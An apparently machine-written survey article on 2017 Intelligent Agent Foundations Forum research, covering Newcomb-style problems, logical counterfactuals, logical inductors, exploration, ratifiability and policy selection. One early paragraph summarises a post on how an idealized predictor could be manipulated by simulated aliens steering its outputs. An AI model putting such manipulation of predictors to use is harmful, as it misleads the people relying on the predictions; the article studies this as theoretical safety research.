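# The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum in 2017: logical counterfactuals, updatelessness and learning with an advisor

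## The forum and the problems it had inherited by 2017

The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum was a small website for mathematical research on idealized agents, decision-makers simple enough to define exactly and often given unlimited computing power. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, opened it to the public in March 2015, and a successor site replaced it in October 2018. In 2017 much of the discussion concerned three problems: how an agent should evaluate actions it does not take, how it can act well without relying on mathematical facts it has already learned, and how it can learn in a world where some mistakes are permanent. The first two come from decision theory, the study of what it means to choose well. They are older than the forum, but a 2016 MIRI paper on probabilities for unproved mathematical statements let people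 state them much more exactly.

### A site apart from LessWrong

Many of the forum's early users came from a closed email group on decision theory or had written about the subject on LessWrong, a group blog about rationality, according to Patrick LaVictoire's *Welcome new contributors*. The forum had run privately for several months before it opened to the public, and MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) lists posts from that period by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Paul Christiano and others. The launch thread, *New forum for MIRI research*, explains that the discussion moved off LessWrong partly because academics whom MIRI sent there wondered why people were discussing polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter on the same site as decision theory. Only members could post freely on the new site, but outsiders could submit links, which became public once two members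 had liked them.

The welcome post also ruled out effective altruism, general philosophy of mind, "non-technical philosophizing", and general advances in machine learning that didn't bear directly on a relevant problem. An earlier wording had also excluded anything that nobody could yet usefully model in mathematics. LaVictoire changed it after a reader objected that it might rule out work on informal examples, which is how people discover what to formalize, and might encourage "cargo cult formalization". The change mattered for decision theory, where most problems start as informal stories about predictors and boxes.

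A harsher critic in the same thread thought that theory cut off from working AI would go to waste, because practice and theory have nearly always advanced together. Existing recommendation engines were showing whisky ads to alcoholics, and the critic argued that MIRI would learn more by building one that respected its creators' values. The critic expected real AI systems to be patchworks of special-purpose techniques, nothing like AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect learner with unlimited computing power, so results about such models might not apply to them. Time was also short in the critic's view, since a theory-first programme would be useless until it was nearly complete and the first general AI was 10 to 15 years away.

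Jessica Taylor, who was working for MIRI while taking a master's degree in AI, replied that designing a safe AI with unlimited computing power is the easier problem, and that one can say little about the realistic version before making some headway on it. Taylor cited Turing, who had worked out the basics of computer science before general-purpose computers existed. Others answered that Charles Babbage had designed such a machine a century earlier for practical ends. Taylor's better argument, about interfaces, was that researchers can state what a learning algorithm has to achieve, and build on that, without knowing how the code achieves it, much as programmers ignore most of the hardware. This argument works only if real systems come close to meeting the stated conditions, and nobody in the thread showed that they would. Taylor granted that a good part of safety research should draw on current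 algorithms, and thought general AI fairly unlikely within 10 to 15 years.

By 2018 the narrow scope had become a reason to replace the site. *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* also mentions that the old forum was hard to maintain and hard for new researchers to join. The AI Alignment Forum launched on 29 October 2018. Habryka (2018) wrote in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* that its developers worked with MIRI to import everything from the old site and forward the old addresses. The 2017 posts and their comment threads are now on both the AI Alignment Forum and LessWrong.

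Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski and Vanessa Kosoy wrote most of the 2017 posts on the three problems, but the forum also covered other topics. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, which was online by June 2017, concerns idealized predictors that consider every program that might have generated their data and give simpler programs more weight. Some of those programs describe whole universes, which might contain aliens who guess that people will rely on the prediction and who choose its content to manipulate them. One possible repair gives more weight to predictors whose output influences more of the universe, but the post's author was pessimistic about getting the weights right. A post of 1 June 2017, *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda*, links to this one. AAMLS is MIRI's research programme on aligning advanced machine-learning systems.

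### Newcomb's problem and the two standard theories

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. In it, a predictor with an excellent record sets two boxes before an agent. One is transparent and holds $1,000, and the other is opaque. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. The predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that one, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both.

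An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the action with the highest expected value, conditional on having taken it. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, as in *Poor one-boxers*, a blog post about a version with smaller sums. Taking one box then has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both has one of $11,000, so the EDT agent takes one. An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the action whose causal effects are best. The money is already in the box or it isn't, and taking both boxes adds $1,000 whatever the probability that it is. The CDT agent therefore takes both and usually leaves with $1,000.

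Philosophers disagree about what this proves. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review of a theory close to those MIRI favoured, defends taking both boxes even when both are transparent. The agent can then see that it will get $1,000 more by taking both, although nearly everyone who reasons this way finds the big box empty. The dispute is about whether to judge a choice by what it adds once the situation is fixed, or by how well agents who choose that way tend to do. The second standard is the natural one for designing an agent, which is what MIRI's researchers wanted to know how to do.

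EDT does worse than CDT on some problems. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an agent that sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who knows whether the scandal is real and can predict the agent perfectly, sends it a demand for $100 million in just two cases: there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is one and the agent will refuse. An EDT agent that receives the demand pays, because paying would be evidence that there is no scandal. CDT correctly refuses, because paying has no influence on the scandal. An agent disposed to pay gets the demand 99.6% of the time and loses about $100.2 million on average, while an agent disposed to refuse loses an average of $0.6 million.

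### Counterfactual mugging and updateless decision theory

Both theories fail by the designer's standard in a case that Vladimir Nesov posed on LessWrong, in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads it gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega asks for the $100. Paying now brings the agent nothing. Before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing had an expected value of zero. CDT and EDT agents refuse, even though before the toss they would have seen the value of agreeing to pay, as LessWrong's entry on *Updateless Decision Theory* points out.

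In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai proposed leaving out the update. Dai treats the agent's decision procedure as a program S and the world as a larger program that runs S. The agent considers how the larger program would turn out for each output S could give. In Nesov's case, S runs in the branch where Omega asks for money, and a routine that predicts S runs in the other. Even after seeing tails, the agent adds up the payoffs from both branches at their original weights of one half. Paying is better if it raises the chance of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point. This approach became updateless decision theory (UDT), in which the agent chooses the policy that looks best from the prior and follows it whatever it observes.

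Commenters under Nesov's post asked why an agent should keep using odds it knows are out of date. The usual answer was that agents who pay do better on average, and that being such an agent means paying even in the bad case. But this makes the right choice depend on which cases the prior includes. One commenter invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. With Nesov's payoffs, paying Omega is the better policy only if the chance of meeting No-mega instead is below about 33%. The quality of UDT's choices therefore depends on its prior, and in 2009 nobody could say what a prior over mathematical facts should look like. Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that would supply the probabilities, and left its design open.

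### Agents that know their own code

Asking what would happen if S gave a different output raises a further difficulty. A deterministic program has exactly one output on a given input, so the question supposes something logically impossible. An agent that knows its own source code still has to ask it, because comparing actions means considering the ones it will not take. A logical counterfactual is a statement about what would follow if a fixed computation gave an output other than the one it gives.

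Causal reasoning does not supply logical counterfactuals. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) illustrates this with a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. An agent using causal decision theory holds the other's action fixed while it varies its own. If the other cooperates with probability p, cooperating yields 2p and defecting yields 2p + 1, so the agent defects, and so does its copy. But one program cannot cooperate while an identical one defects, so the counterfactual has to vary the algorithm's output everywhere the algorithm runs. A graph could include a node for the algorithm itself, but the agent would then need some way to recognise copies of itself written in another programming language, and to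 handle an opponent that mirrors it only 80% of the time.

Proof-based UDT replaces the graph with a search for proofs in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The agent has a description of its own program, A(), and of the environment, E(). It lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through the actions, looking for a proof of "if A() = this action, then E() = this outcome", and it takes the first action for which it finds one. When it plays against its copy, it finds no proof that either action yields 3, then finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, so it cooperates.

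This procedure can fail because in logic an "if–then" statement is true whenever the "if" part is false. Suppose the actions High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1, and the procedure is applied to a trivial program that always outputs Low. Peano Arithmetic proves that this program never outputs Med, so it also proves that if the program outputs Med, the outcome is 3. This second statement is a spurious counterfactual, and one like it can arise for any action that the program provably does not take. If the search reaches Med before High, it names Med as the best action, even though Med yields only 2.

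Tsvi Benson-Tilsen showed in 2014 that the problem disappears when the program under study is the proof-searching agent itself. Suppose the axioms proved that the agent does not take action a. They would then also prove that a leads to the best outcome on the list, and the search would return either a, contradicting the proof, or another action that really does lead to the best outcome. So spurious proofs never lead the agent to a worse outcome. The result requires an oracle that determines whether a proof of any length exists. It does not cover environments involving chance, where the agent must compare expected values and may have to condition on an action whose probability is zero.

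More knowledge can also hurt such an agent. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Vladimir Slepnev, a human and an agent that can simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote in dollars; otherwise neither receives anything. The human writes 9, trusting the agent to foresee it. The agent does, and writes 1 because any higher number would leave it with nothing.

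### A market in mathematical sentences

Dai's subroutine required a theory of reasonable belief about mathematics, and ordinary probability theory cannot provide one. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then that fact follows from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does. A statement must be at least as probable as any statement that implies it, so an ideal Bayesian would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

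Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, treat probabilities as prices. Each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the price on day n is 50 cents, the reasoner assigns the sentence a probability of 50% that day and will buy or sell shares at that price. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process outputs theorems one after another. A trader is a strategy that responds to each day's prices with orders to buy and sell, and it is efficient if a program can generate those orders in polynomial time. A trader exploits the market if it can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. A logical inductor is any computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation, states the central theorem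 that a logical inductor exists for every deductive process.

For example, suppose a program's output on input 7 cannot be both 0 and 1, but the market prices each possibility at 60 cents. A trader who sells one share of each collects $1.20 and will owe at most $1. One such mistake is harmless, but if the market kept making it on inputs 8, 9, 10 and so on, a trader who had spotted the pattern would make unlimited profit. The prices must therefore come to fit the pattern, often long before anyone has run the program. Similarly, if no efficient method predicts the distant digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents. These guarantees hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how long the market takes to learn. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm impractical, and it does not make decisions.

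Logical induction made the old decision problems more precise. The agent's beliefs "before it knew the digit" could now be defined as the prices on some earlier day, so counterfactual mugging with a mathematical fact in place of the coin became a question about a specified algorithm. The agent could also use its conditional probabilities to estimate the value of an action. The price of φ given ψ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ. If these are 30 and 50 cents, the conditional price is 60 cents. A trader can bet at that price by buying one share of "φ and ψ" and selling 0.6 shares of ψ. The sale covers the purchase. If ψ is true, the trader owes 60 cents and receives $1 if φ is also true. If ψ is false, both shares are worthless and the bet is void.

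Let ψ be "the agent takes action a" and φ be a statement about the payoff. If the agent never takes action a, every bet on its payoff is void, so no trader loses money by being wrong about it. Garrabrant considered this one of the two main obstacles to building a decision theory on logical inductors. The other was how to act using prices from an earlier day.

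## Evaluating actions the agent does not take

Garrabrant described both obstacles on 17 April 2017, in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. The 5-and-10 problem illustrates the first. An agent picks either 5 or 10, and its utility is the number it picks divided by ten. Taking 5 yields 0.5 and taking 10 yields 1, so the agent should take 10.

### A rich trader and a void bet

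In Garrabrant's version, the agent makes this choice every day. It first uses a logical inductor's prices to calculate its expected utility conditional on taking 5 and conditional on taking 10. It takes 5 if that has the higher expected utility, and otherwise takes 10. Garrabrant constructed a logical inductor that leads the agent to settle on 5, although one would hope that it settles on 10 with any logical inductor.

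Suppose a single trader starts with most of the money in the market. Every day this trader spends all of it on conditional bets, which push the expected utility of taking 5 to about 0.5 and that of taking 10 to about 0, so the agent takes 5. The bets about 5 were accurate and lose no money. The bets about 10 were absurd, but they are void because the agent didn't take 10. The trader therefore keeps its money and can do the same thing the next day. Other traders are too poor to move the price much, and they can't grow rich by betting that taking 10 would have high utility, since their bets are void too. No trader makes unlimited profits, so the market still counts as a logical inductor.

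A reader asked whether the rich trader was typical of the difficulty, and suggested adding traders who would bet that each action has at least some small probability. Someone replied that the example was worst-case analysis, which people fall back on because a logical inductor's behaviour is hard to work out precisely. They also said that the added traders would not solve the problem, because the bad trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes 10, and it isn't enough for the market to expect that it might.

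Exploration makes the agent sometimes take actions that the market considers very unlikely. Garrabrant's modified agent first checks the price of each action. If the market gives an action a probability below some small number ε, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it compares expected utilities as before. The market can no longer rule out 10, because the agent takes 10 whenever the market comes close to ruling it out. The market also can't predict on which days this will happen. Bets about 10 are now settled, the rich trader loses money on them, and the agent eventually takes 10 on all but a fraction ε of days. Proof-based agents use a similar "chicken rule", which makes an agent take any action it proves it will not take.

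Vladimir Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, commented that proof-based agents don't need the chicken rule if they have an oracle that settles whether any program halts. He thought this suggested that the first obstacle comes from approximating an ideal agent, and that the ideal itself is sound. Sam Eisenstat, another MIRI researcher, agreed that ideas about provability could repair the 5-and-10 example. Suppose the market's prices follow the rules of propositional logic, and every sentence is priced at $1 once someone has proved it. "If the agent takes 10, its utility is 1" has a very short proof. "The agent takes 10 and its utility is 1" must then have the same price as "the agent takes 10". If that price is above zero, the conditional price is 1, however rich the bad trader is.

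Eisenstat thought this was of limited use, because the 5-and-10 problem was only an illustration. In the interesting cases, the agent lacks the computing power to prove what each action leads to and has to generalize from experience. Eisenstat expected these cases to need new ideas. The agent needs experience of unusual actions, and exploration is the obvious way to get it.

### What an agent learns by exploring

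The most obvious objection to exploration is that some actions are disastrous, and an exploring agent that makes many decisions will eventually try them. Garrabrant considered it a more serious problem that the consequences of an action may depend on why the agent took it. In particular, other agents may be able to predict an action taken because it looks best, but not one taken because the exploration rule required it.

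Garrabrant's example changes the utility to (A + 100·P(A=5))/1000, where A is the number the agent takes and P(A=5) is the probability the market assigns that day to the agent taking 5. This is a form of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor knows exactly as much as the agent. An agent that always takes 5 becomes predictable and gets (5 + 100)/1000 = 0.105, while one that always takes 10 gets 10/1000 = 0.010.

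Suppose the agent starts out taking 5 nearly every day but occasionally explores by taking 10. The market did not predict the exploration, so P(A=5) is still close to 1 on those days and the agent gets about 0.110, compared with its usual 0.105. If it starts out taking 10 instead, it gets about 0.010 on a normal day and about 0.005 when it explores by taking 5. In both cases, the agent observes that taking 10 yields 0.005 more. It therefore comes to take 10 almost always, P(A=5) falls close to 0, and the agent's utility drops to about 0.010, less than a tenth of what it would get by usually taking 5.

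Each of those observations is accurate, since 10 pays more at any given price. But exploration relies on being unpredictable, so the agent can never learn from it what would happen to the price if it took 5 predictably. This problem disappears if the predictor is powerful enough to foresee the exploration too, because exploring into 5 then brings the large reward and exploring into 10 forfeits it.

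The same thing happens in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. Suppose the payoffs are the same as in the game between identical programs, and both sides begin by cooperating. When the agent occasionally defects at random, it earns 3 instead of 2, because the opponent could not predict the defection and cooperated. The agent learns that defecting earns more and does it more often. The opponent notices and starts to defect too, but the agent treats the opponent's move as independent of its own, and both end up with 1. The agent conditions on its own actions, as EDT prescribes, and EDT's supporters had expected such an agent to cooperate.

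### Robots that like to smoke

Abram Demski was meanwhile asking whether decision theory needs causal reasoning at all. *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, posted on 2 July 2017, starts from the suspicion that an EDT agent could solve all the standard problems if it chose its policy before learning anything. Such an agent would refuse to pay in the case of the honest researcher and the scandal, which Demski calls XOR blackmail, because a policy of refusing costs less on average. Demski was looking for a problem that CDT gets right and this updateless version of EDT gets wrong.

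The traditional candidate was the smoking lesion. The forum's entry on the *Smoking Lesion* describes an imaginary world where smoking does not cause cancer, but a genetic lesion tends to cause both. A person who enjoys smoking should apparently smoke, as CDT recommends. An EDT agent abstains, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. Demski considered the problem ill-posed. If the people in the story follow EDT, they do not smoke whether or not they have the lesion, so smoking is not correlated with the lesion among them. An old reply on EDT's behalf, the "tickle defence", is that the lesion has to work through something like an urge to smoke, and an agent that has noticed the urge learns nothing more about the lesion by smoking.

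Demski's "steelman", or strongest version of the problem, blocks both replies by using robots that cannot observe themselves. One part of each robot holds its beliefs, and another part uses those beliefs and the robot's utility function to choose actions. The first part can only infer the utility function from what the robot does. Half the robots like smoking and half don't. A hunter uses a list of serial numbers to destroy every robot that likes smoking, whether or not it smokes.

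| Robot and action | Utility if destroyed | Utility if spared |
|---|---:|---:|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | +10 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |
| Other robot smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Other robot abstains | −100 | 0 |

Smoking adds 10 to a smoke-lover's utility whatever the hunter does, so a CDT smoke-lover smokes. An EDT smoke-lover treats smoking as evidence that it will be killed. If all smoke-lovers smoked and the others didn't, a robot that smoked would be certain to die and could expect −90, while one that abstained could expect 0. But if robots smoked only when exploring, smoking would reveal nothing, and smoke-lovers would choose to smoke. The equilibrium is in between, and one commenter worked it out and checked it with a short simulation. With equal numbers of both types, smoke-lovers smoke one and a half times as often as the other robots, which smoke only when exploring. If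 the exploration rate is 1%, smoke-lovers smoke 1.5% of the time. A robot that smokes then has a 60% chance of being a smoke-lover, and both actions have an expected utility of −50, so nearly all smoke-lovers forgo the 10 they would gain from smoking and are killed anyway.

Demski thought that choosing a policy in advance didn't help, because the robots' beliefs were already as uninformed as they could usefully be. He admitted this was a bad way to design an agent, but considered it a plausible extrapolation from the AI systems of the time and a fair model of how little people know about their own values.

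Johannes Treutlein answered in the comments with a case where EDT instead does better than CDT. The hunter still destroys only smoke-lovers, but no robot minds being destroyed. Smoking gives a smoke-lover 10 and later makes it ill, which subtracts 100, unless the hunter destroys it first. A smoke-lover that smokes therefore gets 10 if the hunter destroys it and −90 otherwise. Other robots get −100 from smoking, and every robot gets 0 from abstaining. A CDT smoke-lover gives itself a 50% chance of being a smoke-lover, calculates 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, and abstains. An EDT smoke-lover reasons that only smoke-lovers would ever smoke, so if it smokes, the hunter will destroy it and it will get 10. It therefore smokes, which is the correct choice.

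Treutlein attributed both puzzles to an error in the robots' calculations. A smoke-lover considers that it might be the other type of robot, but it evaluates that possibility with a smoke-lover's utility function. If it used the other robot's utility function there, its choice would give it no evidence about its own tastes, and neither puzzle would arise. This weakens Demski's case against EDT as much as Treutlein's own case against CDT.

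Another commenter defended CDT with a story about a magic sword that rewards good people and makes evil people itch for the rest of their lives. Someone who is secretly good but has reason to think most people are evil would be sensible to leave it alone. A human might feel a warm glow at the thought of wielding the sword and conclude that they are good, but the robots lack that extra information. The defence is persuasive if the robot's choice does not count as information. An EDT robot treats it as information, and in Treutlein's case that makes it 10 better off.

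Demski first tried to fix this by scoring each action by its "gain", meaning how much better it does than the alternative once the agent has updated on taking it. Treutlein showed that this fails in the new case, and Demski conceded the point. Smoking has a gain of 10, but a robot that abstains thinks it has at most a 50% chance of being a smoke-lover, so abstaining has a gain of at least 40.

### Choices that hold up once the agent knows them

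By the first sequel, on 2 October 2017, Demski had nearly given up on CDT and then mostly returned to it. In a new example showing what CDT was missing, a football fan can't remember which team is their favourite, but almost always picks its merchandise on impulse. Offered mugs for several teams, a fan who follows CDT buys nothing, because each mug is probably for the wrong team. A fan who follows EDT buys one, because whichever mug they choose is probably the right one. Demski concluded that EDT confuses evidence with influence, and that CDT avoids this confusion by ignoring the evidence.

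The sequel proposed a rule that keeps the evidence provided by the agent's choice. The agent supposes that it has chosen an action and updates its beliefs on that fact. Holding those beliefs fixed, it compares the causal effects of all its options. The choice is acceptable only if it is still the best option. In symbols, the chosen action c must maximize E(U | c, do(a)) over all actions a, where "do(a)" means that the agent intervenes to take a and learns nothing from doing so.

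In Demski's original case, a smoke-lover that supposes it will abstain sees that smoking would add 10, so abstaining fails the test and smoking passes. In Treutlein's case, a smoke-lover that supposes it will smoke knows it is doomed and is glad to smoke, so smoking passes. But if it supposes it will abstain, it is unsure of its type and smoking looks too risky, so abstaining passes too. The rule therefore permits the right answer here but doesn't require it. The same is true for the football fan, who passes the test by buying any of the mugs or none.

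In the next post of the series, Demski recognized the rule as "ratifiability", a condition that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey had introduced to make EDT behave more like CDT. Sometimes no action meets the condition. In matching pennies, for example, an agent whose opponent has some skill at predicting it wants to switch as soon as it knows what it will do. Demski therefore applied the condition to mixed strategies, which give each action a probability. The agent has to know these probabilities, but not which action will be selected.

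Demski argued in *Mixed Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT* (copies are dated 31 October and 15 November 2017) that this change makes CDT and EDT agree. They can disagree only when an action is evidence about its own unobserved causes. Demski assumes that the agent knows its mixed strategy, that this strategy is the only direct cause of the action, and that every action has at least a small probability. Once the agent knows the strategy, it learns nothing more about what led to the strategy by seeing which action came up. Both theories then give the same expected utilities and the same acceptable strategies.

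CDT and EDT agree on the answers usually associated with CDT. Suppose an agent knows that it and its copy will each defect 99% of the time, with separate random numbers determining when each one defects. The agent's action then gives no evidence about the copy's, so even an EDT agent defects. An EDT agent also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor cannot foresee the random numbers. In a later summary, *CDT=EDT?*, Demski recalled discovering that EDT often did not behave in such problems as its reputation suggested.

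Demski had already seen this in agents that use logical inductors. One version, modelled on EDT, judges an action by the expected utility conditional on taking it. Another, modelled on CDT, conditions on taking the action as exploration, in the hope that random choices will remove misleading correlations. The EDT version takes both boxes when the predictor uses the same logical inductor as the agent. The CDT version pays in XOR blackmail because it learns to treat the disaster as an effect of refusing. The blackmailer can predict even the agent's exploration, so when the agent receives a letter and explores, the disaster is real if it refuses and not if it pays.

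Demski proposed a "law of logical causality" to cover such predictors. If learning about an event would change an agent's probability for its own action, the agent must treat the event as an effect of the action. A perfect predictor's forecast then counts as an effect, so a CDT agent takes one box.

XOR blackmail is a problem for the argument because an agent that learns about causes by experiment will conclude that paying the researcher prevents a scandal, when it plainly doesn't. After a discussion with Benja Fallenstein, Demski wrote in a note added to the post on mixed strategies that its framework couldn't represent this case, and that the case seemed to be a counterexample to the spirit of the argument. Demski still had no account of where the intuitive idea of causality comes from.

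Demski acknowledged that philosophers have long known that the two theories tend to agree for agents with enough self-knowledge. Philosophers still distinguish them because they think a theory of rationality should also cover agents that know themselves poorly. Demski expected advanced AI systems to have enough self-knowledge, since logical inductors acquire it without special effort. Demski thought there is basically one notion of a counterfactual for such agents, and that it gives poor results in Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Demski recommended tackling those problems by other means, including updateless reasoning and bargaining.

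### Taylor's alternatives

Jessica Taylor later solved the original example without exploration. In *EDT Solves 5 and 10 with Conditional Oracles*, an idealized oracle answers the agent's questions about conditional probabilities, including questions about the oracle itself. If an action has probability zero, the oracle's answer must be a limit of the answers it would give if every action had some positive probability. Taking 10 yields 1 however small its probability is, so the limit is also 1 and the agent takes 10. Demski (2018) used this framework to remove one assumption from the argument that CDT and EDT agree. Of the assumptions that remained, the hardest to accept was that only the agent's strategy influences how its random choices turn out.

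Taylor has also argued against logical counterfactuals altogether, because they describe worlds that contradict themselves. Suppose a robot with source code A takes action X and afterwards wants to say that it could have taken Y. One response is that there is no fact about what would have happened. On this view, the robot didn't know its action beforehand and chose based on what it could prove would follow from each option. Proof-based UDT works like this, and it has to deal with spurious counterfactuals. Taylor came to prefer the answer that if the robot had taken Y, its source code would not have been A.

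Demski objected that this could badly mislead an agent. Suppose an agent has learned from long experience that the left path yields 10 and the right path 5. To consider going right, it must imagine being a different program that goes right despite that experience. Worlds containing such a program may be very different from the real one, and in some of them the right path may yield 100. Taylor replied that it is even stranger to imagine the same optimizing program going right when left is obviously better, but agreed that the proposal was not yet a well-worked-out theory.

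## Acting as if a mathematical fact were not yet known

Garrabrant's second obstacle remains even if an agent evaluates all its actions correctly. The agent again takes 5 or 10, but now it also knows a bit b, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The predictor doesn't know b. It is otherwise much more powerful than the agent: it can foresee exploration, and it knows exactly what the agent would do for either value of b. The agent's utility is

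(A + b·100·Q(A=5 | b=0))/1000

where A is the number the agent takes and Q(A=5 | b=0) is the probability, according to the predictor, that the agent takes 5 if b is 0. When b is 1, the agent is therefore paid for what it would have done if b had been 0.

| Policy | Utility if b=0 | Utility if b=1 | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always take 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0100 |
| Always take 5 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.0550 |
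| Take 5 if b=0 and 10 if b=1 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |
| Take 10 if b=0 and 5 if b=1 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.0075 |

An agent that learns from experience doesn't learn the best of these policies. When b is 0, the large reward is multiplied by zero, so taking 10 yields 0.005 more than taking 5. When b is 1, the large reward depends on what the agent would do if b were 0, which its present action can't change, so taking 10 again yields 0.005 more. The agent therefore ends up always taking 10 and gets less than a fifth of what it could.

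Garrabrant admitted that the problem looks contrived but thought similar situations come up all the time. People who don't know a secret may refuse to say so, even when refusing hurts them socially, because the habit would protect them if they did know one. Poker players face the same problem whenever their bets might reveal their cards.

Because of this obstacle, an agent would also prefer to rewrite itself to follow a different decision theory. Before it learns b, it can foresee that it will take 10 either way, and it would do better to commit to taking 5 if b is 0. Garrabrant considered this failure of "reflective stability" a bad sign for any decision theory, and especially for people's ability to understand what an agent built on it would do.

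UDT solves the problem for a Bayesian agent, which can choose its policy using a prior in which b is still uncertain. A logical inductor has no such prior to go back to. Its prices change when the deductive process proves something, but also as traders enter the market and gain or lose money. Its earliest prices may be close to arbitrary.

One attempt to supply a prior used universal inductors, which are roughly logical inductors that are given no theorems and whose prices always form a proper probability distribution. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains why this doesn't work. A short program can generate the digits of π, but a sequence that matches π for a long time and then departs from it is much harder to describe. A powerful universal inductor therefore assigns high probability to the true digits, even without information that they come from arithmetic.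 An agent using this prior couldn't reason as if a digit could still go either way, because the prior would already favor the true one.

### Averaging over many problems

Later in 2017, Demski asked whether a solution to Garrabrant's first obstacle would also solve the second. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* assumes that the agent has a trustworthy system of logical counterfactuals and considers counterfactual mugging with a logical coin. Omega uses a distant digit of π instead of tossing a coin, and asks for the $100 if the digit is even. If the agent works out that the digit is even, it refuses, because no sensible counterfactual implies that paying might make the digit odd.

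Paying does look better over a series of such muggings, each using the next digit of π. About half the digits are odd, so always paying earns the same average of $4,950 as in the original problem. Demski's "average decision theory" uses this fact. The agent has a finite list of strategies. In each round, it calculates the average utility it would have earned by following each strategy in all earlier rounds. It switches to the best one only if its current strategy is behind by more than a small margin ε. The margin keeps it from switching back and forth forever.

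Demski proved that this works under two conditions. The average utility of each strategy must converge to a limit, and the series must be "tail-dependent", which means that two strategies that make the same choices from some round onward have the same long-run average, however they differed before. Early mistakes can affect later rounds, but not the long-run average. Under these conditions, the agent's average utility converges to within ε of the best strategy's. In the proof, the agent stops switching strategies once the averages have nearly stopped moving. From then on it acts like one of the strategies on the list, so by tail-dependence it has the same long-run average as that strategy, which can't be more than ε below any other strategy's.

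If a single early decision matters forever, the second condition fails and the agent ignores the lasting effect. A more basic weakness is that the right answer depends on how someone arranges the problems into a series. If the series contains only the muggings where the digit is even, an agent that pays loses $100 every time, so under the theory it should refuse, even though its situation is the same as in the broader series. Demski compared the choice of series to the choice of a prior in UDT, and suggested using the broader series when there is no reason to do otherwise. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it doesn't determine how broad the series should be.

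A commenter thought the averaging introduced artificial uncertainty about logic. They asked whether an agent should "un-update" from what it now knows or start from some logical prior that existed "at the beginning of time". Demski replied that un-updating means picking a particular fact, pretending not to know it, and returning the logical inductor to an earlier state. An agent using average decision theory instead uses the inductor's latest estimates and pretends not to know which problem in the series it is facing.

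### Letting an earlier market choose

Demski's next method did return to an earlier state of the inductor. *Predictable Exploration* had already sketched the idea, calling it "a hackish version of logical updatelessness". Demski published the full version on 1 December 2017 in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. To make decision n, the agent first runs its market only to day f(n), where f(n) is much smaller than n. It uses that day's prices to choose a policy, which is a program that takes the prices of day n as input and outputs an action. It then runs the market to day n and does what the policy prescribes. If f(n) is the natural logarithm of n, for example, the agent chooses the policy for its millionth decision using prices from about day 14.

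With m = f(n), the chosen policy is the p that maximizes

Eₘ(U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p)

where Eₘ is the expected value according to the prices of day m. The formula uses an unspecified problem x because n may be so large that the early market has no prices for sentences about it. The market instead considers any problem for which a policy would be chosen on day m. The agent also explores now and then by picking a policy at random, which ensures that it solves the 5-and-10 problem.

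In the logical-coin mugging, the agent pays as long as the market on day f(n) can't yet compute the digit, because paying is still the better policy by that market's prices. The same reasoning favours the best policy in Garrabrant's problem, since the early market has not computed the bit for day n.

Policy selection also handles Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. An agent that runs the predictor's program knows what is in the opaque box and is tempted to take both boxes. The predictor can't follow the agent's whole calculation, but it can learn that such agents take both, so it leaves the box empty. With policy selection, the agent chooses its policy early enough for the predictor to reproduce the choice. The early market can't yet predict what the predictor will do, but its estimates can reflect that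 the prediction depends on the policy, so they favour taking one box. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% sure that the agent will take only that one, the best policy is to take one box just over 95% of the time.

In XOR blackmail, another of Demski's cases, the agent refuses to pay because the chance of a scandal is the same under either policy. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Demski guessed that agents might cooperate slightly more often than they expect the other player to, although this is not an equilibrium because either player could gain by cooperating a little less.

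In another example, a creator runs an agent only if it will predictably plant flowers. Planting them is bad for the agent, but not as bad as never existing. The agent plants them if it chose its policy before it could infer that it exists, but may not plant them if it already has axioms about itself on day f(n).

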